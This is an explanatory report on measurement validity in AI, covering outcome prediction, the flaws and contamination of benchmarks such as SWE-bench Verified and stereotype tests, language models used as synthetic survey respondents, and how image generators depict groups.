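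Some outcomes were much more predictable. The highest R² was 0.63, for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent. Height reached 0.62 and household income 0.53. Parents' outcomes were easier to predict (median 0.11) than those of the young people (0.02). Composite scores, which combine several survey answers, were somewhat easier to predict than single answers (0.06 compared with 0.02), as expected if chance variations partly cancel out.

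The complicated models also added little. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a simple regression on the single most useful feature, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. For 31% of outcomes, the simple model did better. For height, the winner gained about 0.3 over a model that used only sex, but the simple model nearly matched it once the team added the child's height percentile at age 9.

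These results come from 2,121 families, half of the sample, and the team is keeping the other half for a final check. A larger dataset might allow better predictions, and the study did not include newer methods, such as models pretrained on many different tables. The models also had to predict six years ahead, a long time in a child's life, whereas social services often predict only weeks or months ahead. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models were trained and tested on children of the same generation. The results agree with an earlier competition on the same survey, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes and the best entries only modestly outperformed a four-variable model designed by an expert.

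Asking better questions may improve predictions more than adding people to the data. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a much larger population register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

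## Benchmark scores and what they are taken to mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers treat a model's average score as a measure of an ability, such as reasoning, or a risk, such as repeating stereotypes. The textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021) points out that a dataset also implicitly determines which problem practitioners solve, so a poor benchmark can misdirect research as well as misrepresent a model.

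### From a claim to a score

Several choices lie between a claim about a model and the score that supports it.

| | "The model reasons" | "The model is unbiased" |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Solving maths problems that take several steps | Not favouring stereotypes about social groups |
| Tasks | School word problems | Pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without |
| Scoring | The final answer must match the correct one | Which sentence the model rates as more probable |
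| Score | Share of problems solved | Share of pairs in which the stereotype gets the higher rating (ideally 50%) |

The middle column describes GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems that *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses as a worked example. GSM8K's makers wrote that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. The problems also require arithmetic. The makers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not, so two scores can differ because only one model had one. Models have also done much worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because their training data included some of the originals, which researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that its makers should have explained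 more clearly how it relates to "logical reasoning".

Scoring can go wrong even when the tasks are good. Suppose a maths benchmark accepts answers only in a particular format. Model A solves 80% of the problems but formats only three-quarters of its correct answers properly, so it scores 60%. Model B solves 65% and always gets the format right, so it scores 65%. A reader would wrongly conclude that model B is better at maths.

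With "unbiased", the trouble starts at the construct, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose a definition that makes the disagreement explicit. A system is fair if, for every d and any two groups s and s′,

F(benefit | s, d) = F(benefit | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of benefit or harm that the system causes people, d is whatever justifies treating them differently, and s is whatever does not. Suppose a chatbot writes job references. The benefit is the strength of the letter, d is the person's work record, and s is their sex. The chatbot is fair if men and women with equal records get equally strong letters. But someone has to decide whether a career break to raise children is part of the record. Two testers who disagree about that could reach opposite verdicts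 on the same letters.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then picked the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered 21 questions about each. When a second expert repeated 46 of the reviews, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the study's percentages are approximate.

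Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested idea, such as harmlessness. Convenience sampling, or using whatever tasks are easily available, supplied all the tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some in another 27.0%. This can subtly skew a test. For example, the American maths competition AIME forbids calculators, so its problems contain numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do with awkward numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

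Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample of all the questions the makers could have asked, the margin of error is about ±3.5 points, so a rival that scores 82% may be no better. Comparing the two models question by question would usually narrow the margin, but a reader who has only the two percentages can't do that.

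Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define the construct, measure only that construct, and sample tasks that represent it. They also recommend that developers explain the limits of any data they reuse, check for contamination, keep some tasks secret, report uncertainty, study the models' errors, and explain why the tasks support the claim. The review omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for those.

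### Stereotype tests, item by item

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. The right-hand column of the table describes roughly how CrowS-Pairs works. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that both tests define a stereotype only in general terms. The online workers who helped build them therefore had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

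A 2021 study by Blodgett and colleagues examined such tests item by item and, according to Truong and colleagues, found typos, missing words, pairs that differed in more than one way, and comparisons between groups or attributes that are not comparable. In an invented pair such as "The old woman couldn't park" and "The young man couldn't park", the sentences differ in both age and sex, so we can't tell from a model's preference which difference it is responding to. A typo lowers the probability a model assigns to a sentence, whichever group the sentence mentions.

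Such faults can hide bias or create the appearance of it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs are faulty, and a model rates the stereotype higher in 70% of the 600 sound pairs. If the faults make its choices on the other 400 effectively random, it scores 62% (420 + 200 out of 1,000), which is closer to the ideal of 50% than its 70% on the sound pairs. But if typos are mostly in the sentences without a stereotype, an unbiased model might choose the stereotype in 300 of the 600 sound pairs and 300 of the 400 faulty ones, and score 60%, almost the same as the biased model.

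Even with perfect items, a score of 50% can be misleading. A model that rates the stereotype higher in 90% of pairs about women and 10% of pairs about men would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

### SWE-bench Verified

Until 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether models can fix software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its version of the code passes tests it cannot see.

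The benchmark was a corrected version of an earlier one. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how 93 software developers checked the tasks, with three people reviewing each. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the remaining tasks contained errors, and it now marks the benchmark as "flawed".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores that February. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests covered faults that the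 description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check for two more.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. Even if all the others are sound, a model that repaired every fault as described but did not meet the hidden requirements would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

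Models could still score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

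OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The recommendation had lasted less than five months, according to the dates in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The faults therefore raised some results and lowered others, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct the scores.

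### Whose knowledge a test represents

A test without errors can still represent only one part of the world's knowledge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 English questions in 57 subjects. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages, but the translations still include the questions about US history and US law.

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, 4% for South Asian culture and 1.1% for African culture. North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of the region labels. A high score on a Hindi translation of MMLU is therefore weak evidence that a model has the knowledge that people in India need from it.

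The team then ranked 14 models in 42 languages, using all the annotated questions, only the culturally sensitive ones, and only the rest. Compared with the ranking on all the questions, an average of 5.7 models changed place on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. Part of this difference is expected, because the other questions make up 72% of the full set and their ranking is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The two groups of questions also cover different subjects. The humanities supply 55.8% of the culturally sensitive questions and 10.1% of the others, while science, technology and maths supply 2.9% and 45.0%. A model might move up on the culturally sensitive questions because it is better at history than at physics, regardless of what it knows about the West. The study shows that rankings depend on the mix of questions, but it doesn't isolate the effect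 of culture.

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, argue that anyone who calls a test representative should be able to say what and whom it represents. Their example is a model that detects hate speech in Portuguese and will be used worldwide. A random sample of Portuguese posts would be mostly Brazilian, so it would reveal little about Angola or Mozambique. The same word can also mean different things in different places ("bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil).

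Bergman and colleagues recommend that a test cover the variety of hate speech within each community, whatever the community's size. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful phrases as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, even though far more people live in Brazil. Because the examples wouldn't match each community's share of the population, developers would need to report results for each community separately. Few test makers plan for this. Of the datasets in 32 papers that Bergman and colleagues read from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, only three were built with explicit consideration of groups of people. The advice is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, since its developers don't know who will use it or for what.

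### Evaluation as social science

Wallach and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause, which is that developers go straight from a vague idea to a set of test questions. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology, and one of their frameworks adds a step in between. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term, such as "demeaning text".
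2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe. Here it might name three social groups and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease.
3. The measurement instruments are the tools for finding those things, such as instructions for annotators and a rule for adding up their counts.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

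Testers then check the numbers for validity, using the tests described earlier for health scores, and revise the definition or the instruments if necessary.

The written definition lets people who can't read code object to it. In Wallach and colleagues' example, members of the chosen groups might point out that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". If the definition existed only as code, they would have little chance of noticing the omission. The definition also helps testers find the source of an error. If the list omits slurs, hiring better annotators will not help, but if annotators miss slurs that are on the list, better training might.

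People say that maths benchmarks measure "mathematical reasoning", but some of their makers set out to measure "problem-solving abilities" and others a model's potential contribution to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that some scores vary with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

### Whether a benchmark need only rank or predict

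One reply is that none of this matters if a benchmark ranks models correctly or predicts how well they will do later. An entrance exam can pick out good students even if nobody agrees on what it measures. Wallach and colleagues answer a similar objection, that current tests are flawed but "kind of work", by saying that this is no longer enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Their answer gives a reason to want better tests, but not evidence that the rankings are wrong.

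A fault that affects all models equally lowers their scores without changing their order. Correcting the wrong labels in ImageNet's test set, for example, left the ranking of 34 image models largely unchanged. But contamination, strict answer formats and the mix of subjects can affect some models more than others.

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review repairs by five models. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, but approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below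 the benchmark scores, and the reviewers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. Common reasons were poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the fault.

A model that scored 60% would have resolved far fewer than 60% of real software faults. METR warns against treating this result as a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

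METR's results suggest that benchmark comparisons between models can be rough, though METR does not object to making them. Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, yet the reviewers approved hardly any more of the newer model's repairs. GPT-5 passed on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was clearly lower in quality. These results cover only five models and one benchmark, so they are only weak evidence about rankings in general.

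Researchers can also check whether benchmarks agree with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of the earlier validity tests, convergent and discriminant validity, to groups of benchmarks such as those for mathematical reasoning. The simplest statistical model for this treats each score as

score = (weight × shared ability) + (something specific to that test) + error

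If the maths tests agree no more closely with each other than with tests of coding or general knowledge, they probably measure some broader capability. But tests can also agree because they share a fault, as with the two risk scores based on arrests. For example, the answers to all the maths tests may have been in a model's training data.

Whether a benchmark's ranking of models is enough depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two models for work much like the benchmark's tasks may need only the ranking. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how capable it is, because the best of several models may still be unsafe. OpenAI uses forecasts of coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, which guides such decisions. A benchmark meant to predict later performance also needs a measure of that performance, and that measure can be flawed. In METR's study,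 the measure was the judgement of reviewers who rejected about a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted.

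## Language models used in place of survey respondents

Some companies and researchers use language models to estimate what people think without asking them. A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would, and researchers often call a set of them a silicon sample. They are used mainly to save time and money. Interviewing a thousand people can take months, while a model can answer for a thousand described people in minutes.

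Suppose a city's transport agency wants to know whether residents would accept a higher bus fare in return for more buses.

1. The agency writes profiles of 1,000 imaginary residents, with the same mix of ages, incomes and districts as the census.
2. It puts one profile into a prompt, followed by the question and the possible answers.
3. It records the result. It can ask the model for a single answer, such as "support", or for a probability for each answer, such as 70% support and 30% oppose. With some models it can also read off the probability of each answer as the next word.
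4. It does the same for the other profiles and adds up the answers.

Matching the census only ensures the right mix of descriptions. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even with an exact mix, the estimates would be biased if the model's answers for each group differed from those of the group's real members.

### The case for synthetic respondents

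The founding study is *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023). They turned the records of thousands of people in a long-running American election survey into short descriptions, and asked a language model how each person had voted. The model's answers matched people's actual votes about 90% of the time, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a report by the American survey company Verasight. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions included each person's party, which is enough to guess most Americans' votes.

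Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how personal characteristics relate to opinions. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from those based on a human survey. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period.

Those models are now old, and recent defenders often use richer descriptions of people. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent based on detailed information about one real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a project that interviewed more than 1,000 people and built a twin of each. The twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers when asked again. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the twins would match 68%. The paper also cites another set of twins that reproduced only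 about half of the experimental effects tested.

The strongest current defence is that language models can predict the results of experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues make this case in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026. The computer scientist Ben Recht is sceptical of silicon samples, but in his blog post *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) he writes that language models are excellent at prediction. He cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which they predicted the results of economists' randomised trials, published in 2026, with surprising accuracy.

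Models might predict the results of experiments well even when their estimates of opinion are wrong. If a model overstates support for the bus fare by 10 points among both people who have read a leaflet about it and people who haven't, its estimate of the leaflet's effect can still be right, because the two errors cancel. The Facebook vaccine survey was more accurate about weekly changes than about levels for a similar reason.

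Recht objects that predicting something is different from measuring it. Analysts can forecast an election from economic growth and the president's approval ratings without interviewing any voters, but the forecast doesn't measure what voters think. The vote count will show whether the forecast was right, but no later count will show how many residents really favoured the higher fare, so a model's record in elections or trials is only indirect evidence about its answer on the fare.

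### Tests against surveys and an election

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, compared synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. It found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. For example, if 97% of synthetic respondents supported a policy that 75% of people support, the results would leave out most of the policy's opponents.

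Pew Research Center is not a neutral judge of synthetic samples, since it said in a May 2026 interview that it interviews only real people and has ethical and scientific concerns about replacing them. It was already warning that synthetic samples stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republicans' views worse than Democrats'. Recht also asks which result to believe when a synthetic sample and an online panel disagree, since human samples have errors too.

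An election is a better check because officials count the votes. Verasight created 1,000 synthetic voters for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races in November 2026, and had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimate how likely each was to vote for each party. Verasight finalized its forecasts five weeks before election day, so the results could not have influenced them.

| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages from the same day |
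|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic surveys do badly. It also built the synthetic method it tested, and a company that sells silicon samples might have built a better one. But fixing the forecasts in advance limits how far this interest could have influenced the result.

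The evidence that polls are better is weak. Much of the difference comes from the lean towards Republicans. Without it, the typical errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points. The 14 races took place on the same day in the same national mood, so they provide little more than one observation of that lean. The synthetic voters also depended on real data, because Verasight adjusted them to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification.

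Elections are also among the easiest subjects for a model, because so much has been written about how different groups vote. In an earlier test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight tried to build the strongest version of the method it could. The estimates were off by about 2 points on questions that pollsters ask often, but by up to 12.8 points on others. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 hardly changed the error, most of which came from the model.

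### Predicting one person's answer

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether language models can predict a person's survey answers better than a simple lookup table. Four models from Anthropic and Meta received the profiles of real respondents and predicted their answers to ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The table, built from half of the human data, listed the most common answer among people with similar characteristics.

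On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. A standard regression on the same characteristics reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and all four models were at least 11 percentage points worse. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the models ahead.

This comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the table requires real answers to the same question, and people use silicon samples when they have no such answers. But it shows that the models' answers added no information beyond the demographic facts.

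The models did much better on the overall spread of answers. When Chen and colleagues asked them for probabilities instead of single answers, the combined results for the American questions closely matched those of real people. The training data may have included results from these long-running surveys, so the models could do worse on a new question.

Small changes in the prompt also affected the answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the two Anthropic models' answers to the American questions, and 14% and 23% of their answers to the international ones. Repeating the same prompt changed only 1% to 3% of answers to the American questions.

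### Correct totals from wrong groups

A silicon sample can match the whole population and still misrepresent every group in it. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose three measures that reveal this. All three depend on the distance between two sets of answers. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the shares who say yes. On a scale with K ordered options, it is

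d(p, q) = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|) / (K − 1)

Here P₁ is the share of the first set who choose option 1, P₂ is the share who choose option 1 or 2, and so on up to option K − 1. The Qs are the same shares for the second set. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical, and 1 if everyone in one set chooses the lowest option and everyone in the other chooses the highest. Moving 30% of people by one step on a four-point scale gives a distance of 0.1.

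- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group.
- Adaptability compares the amount of variation between groups. Divide the median distance between pairs of groups in the model's answers by the median distance in the survey, and call the result A. The score is A or 1/A, whichever is smaller, so halving and doubling the real differences both score 0.5.
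- Structure is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is high if the pairs of groups that are furthest apart in the survey are also furthest apart in the model's answers. Negative values count as 0.

The overall score is the cube root of accuracy × adaptability × structure, so a model that gets 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall.

The example below simplifies one from da Silva and colleagues. Three equal-sized groups answer a yes-or-no question, and three models simulate their answers.

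| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, share saying yes | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Group C | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| **Everyone** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| Accuracy | | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Adaptability | | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Structure | | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall score | | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

All three models get the total exactly right and have the same accuracy. Model 1 removes the differences between groups, and model 2 doubles them. Model 3 gets the amount of difference right but between the wrong groups, since A and C are furthest apart in the survey, while A and B are furthest apart in the model's answers.

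The team tested eight models on four questions from the World Values Survey, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents from five countries and three survey rounds into as many as 687 groups by sex, age, education, employment and marital status. With different versions of the models and two ways of reading their answers, the tests covered 164 combinations. The median score was 0.83 for accuracy and 0.06 for structure. Structure was the weakest of the three scores in 159 of the combinations.

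An accuracy of 0.83 is also lower than a simple baseline achieves. Giving every group the survey's average answer would score between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and it did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) similarly reports that, for three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada, assigning every group the average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

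The happiness question had about 27,000 respondents, or 39 per group on average, so some of the differences between groups in the survey are random. Even a second survey of the same populations would not score 1 on the structure test, but chance is unlikely to explain a median of 0.06. In an earlier study of the same groups, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that a simple statistical model based on demographics predicted the groups' answers better than language models did.

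Further training on survey data did not solve the problem. Da Silva and colleagues trained six of the models on other questions from the same survey, using answers typical of Germany or of Mexico. The Mexican training moved the models' answers for Mexicans closer to the country's average, but the overall score for Mexico fell by 0.01. The German training moved sampled answers away from the German average. Results varied widely between models, but the typical adaptability score fell in both countries, from 0.75 to 0.50 for Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 for Mexico. This makes sense because the training material gave one typical national answer to each question, with no information about how groups within the country differ.

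The study covers only five countries and four questions, and all the prompts were in English. The team also trained one small model on the answers of separate groups. This approach seems more promising, but structure was still the model's lowest score.

### Flattened or exaggerated groups

Researchers disagree about whether models make groups look too alike or too different. Boelaert and colleagues found the groups too alike. On a question about happiness, the median distance between groups was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in the answers of one model, Mixtral. Chen and colleagues found that most of the models' gaps between groups were two to four times as large as the real ones.

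| Study | What the profiles or groups included | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Boelaert and colleagues | Country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment, marital status | Too small |
| da Silva and colleagues, without extra training | The same | Too small in 43 of 52 combinations, too large in 9 |
| Verasight, Senate elections | Demographics, matched to past votes and party identification | Mostly the right direction, but too small |
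| Chen and colleagues | Demographics, plus political views and party (United States) or country (international) | Too large |
| Pew | Detailed profiles | Too large |
| Ratto | Sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income, employment | Too small or too large, depending on the topic |

Separating differences within groups from differences between groups resolves part of the disagreement. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models understate the diversity within a group, which is compatible with exaggerating the gaps between groups. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives support a policy. A model that always gives the most likely answer for each profile will show every liberal supporting it and every conservative opposing it. This removes all disagreement within each group and widens the gap between them from 10 points to 100.

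Studies also use different measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. Boelaert and colleagues measured the distance between groups' answers. Chen and colleagues measured how much groups differ in their share of answers at the high end of a scale, and how much of the total variation in answers group membership explains. Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10. In the model's version, three-quarters of group 1 answer 5 and the rest answer 6, while three-quarters of group 2 answer 6 and the rest answer 5.

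| | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, group 1 and group 2 | 5.0 and 6.0 | 5.25 and 5.75 |
| Gap between the averages | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Share answering 6 or more, group 1 and group 2 | 40% and 60% | 25% and 75% |
| Gap between those shares | 20 points | 50 points |
| Variation explained by group | 6% | 25% |

(The figures for real people assume a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2.) The gap between the model's group averages is half the real one, so a distance measure would show flattening. But the model's answers vary so little within each group that the gap at the high end is two and a half times the real one, and group membership explains four times as much of the variation as it does among real people.

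Measurement can't account for all of the exaggeration, because some of the gaps Chen and colleagues found hardly exist among real people. When asked whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers they differed by 74. A company that used this model to find which group holds an attitude most strongly would have picked the wrong group for half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The larger Anthropic model exaggerated more than the smaller one, so greater capability did not reduce the exaggeration.

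Another likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' American profiles stated each person's political views and party, while Boelaert and colleagues' did not. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic detail at a time and found that every detail affected the models' answers, producing demographic effects with no support in the human data. Adding details to a profile may therefore add false differences to a model's answers.

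Topic also matters, but the studies don't agree on how. Da Silva and colleagues tested models without extra training and found that differences were always too small for happiness and political ideology, and too large only for religious attendance and trust. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most strongly for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found that on some questions models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

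These results don't support a general correction, such as halving every gap in a silicon sample. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Rescaling also can't fix a wrong structure. Of the nine combinations in which da Silva and colleagues found too much variation, only one had a structure correlation above 0.1.

### Correcting synthetic answers with interviews

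A small number of interviews can correct the average error of a large silicon sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out the method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. It resembles the correction that Zhang and colleagues applied to estimates of coffee fields from satellite images. The formula is

estimate = average synthetic answer + average of (real answer − synthetic answer) among the people interviewed

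Suppose the transport agency has profiles of 10,000 real residents, and the model predicts that 62% of them support the higher fare. The agency also interviews 500 other residents, chosen at random, and runs their profiles through the same model. The model predicts that 300 of them (60%) support the fare, but only 255 (51%) say so in the interviews. The model overestimates support by 9 points in this group, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

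The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of synthetic answers / N + variance of (real − synthetic) / n)

where N is 10,000 and n is 500. If the model gave the right answer for 405 of the 500 people (81%), the margin is ±3.9 points. The interviews alone would give 51% with a margin of ±4.4 points, so the 10,000 synthetic answers have helped only a little. If the model had been right about only 295 people (59%), with the same totals, the margin would be ±5.6 points, and the agency would have done better to ignore the model.

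A later version of the method avoids that problem by giving the synthetic answers less weight when they predict real answers poorly. If r is the correlation between people's real and synthetic answers, and there are many more synthetic answers than interviews, n interviews combined with the synthetic answers give an estimate about as precise as n / (1 − r²) interviews alone.

| Correlation between real and synthetic answers | What 500 interviews are worth |
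|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 |
| 0.4 | 595 |
| 0.6 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 |

The gain therefore depends on predicting individuals, which Chen and colleagues found models do no better than a lookup table. In their data, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, so a model given only a person's political views can't achieve an r² above 0.10. Even a perfect model of that kind would make 500 interviews worth about 556. For confidence in banks, where political views explain 1.5%, the figure is 508. Adding more characteristics would raise these figures, and a digital twin based on a long interview might raise them considerably, but someone would first have to conduct the long interviews. An ordinary regression can also replace the language model in the formula, and it predicted better in Chen and colleagues' American data.

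Any flaw in the interviews also carries over to the corrected estimate. If supporters of the fare are more willing than opponents to talk to the agency, the corrected estimate will be too high, as the vaccine surveys' estimates were. An agency that wants to compare groups has to correct the estimate for each group separately. If 25 of the 500 people belong to a minority, and the model is as accurate for them as for everyone else, the margin of error for that group is about ±17 points, compared with ±20 from the interviews alone.

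The method is therefore most useful when an organisation can afford a modest random sample, already has profiles of many more people, and has a model that predicts their answers well. It can't help with a question that nobody has been asked. An organisation that already runs surveys can get some idea of how well a model would do on new questions by testing it on old ones. *Necessary for What?* outlines such an audit to decide which estimates may use a respondent's personal details. But a model that does well on old questions may not do well on new ones, as Verasight's larger errors on less familiar questions suggest.

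Silicon samples used without any interviews are safest where researchers will catch a mistake before anyone relies on it. Researchers can use them to try out a questionnaire before giving it to people, or to choose which of several experiments to run. The evidence does not support using them alone to report what a population thinks, and still less what a minority within it thinks. Publishing synthetic answers as if they came from people could also make later checks harder. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that such answers could enter both the training data of future models and the human data used to test them, so that the models would match the test data even where both are wrong.

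## How image and text generators depict groups

Pictures and stories made by generative models can misdescribe a group, just as survey answers attributed to it can. A sentence can mention a doctor without saying more about them, but a realistic picture has to show a doctor with an apparent sex, age and skin colour. If the prompt (the user's written request) leaves these out, the generator has to supply them.

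### What fills the gaps in a prompt

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Many start with random noise and turn it step by step into an image that fits the prompt, so the same prompt gives a different person each time.

Which people an image generator depicts depends first on its training images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that women were over-represented in the sexual images that the company filtered out of its training data. Strict filters therefore made a model less likely to depict women at all, and OpenAI loosened some of them for DALL·E 3.

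Captions affect what a model learns because they link words to pictures. If people mention a mechanic's sex mainly when she is a woman, women will make up a smaller share of the pictures captioned only "mechanic" than of all the collection's pictures of mechanics. After training, developers also tune models to produce pictures that users like or that show a wider range of people.

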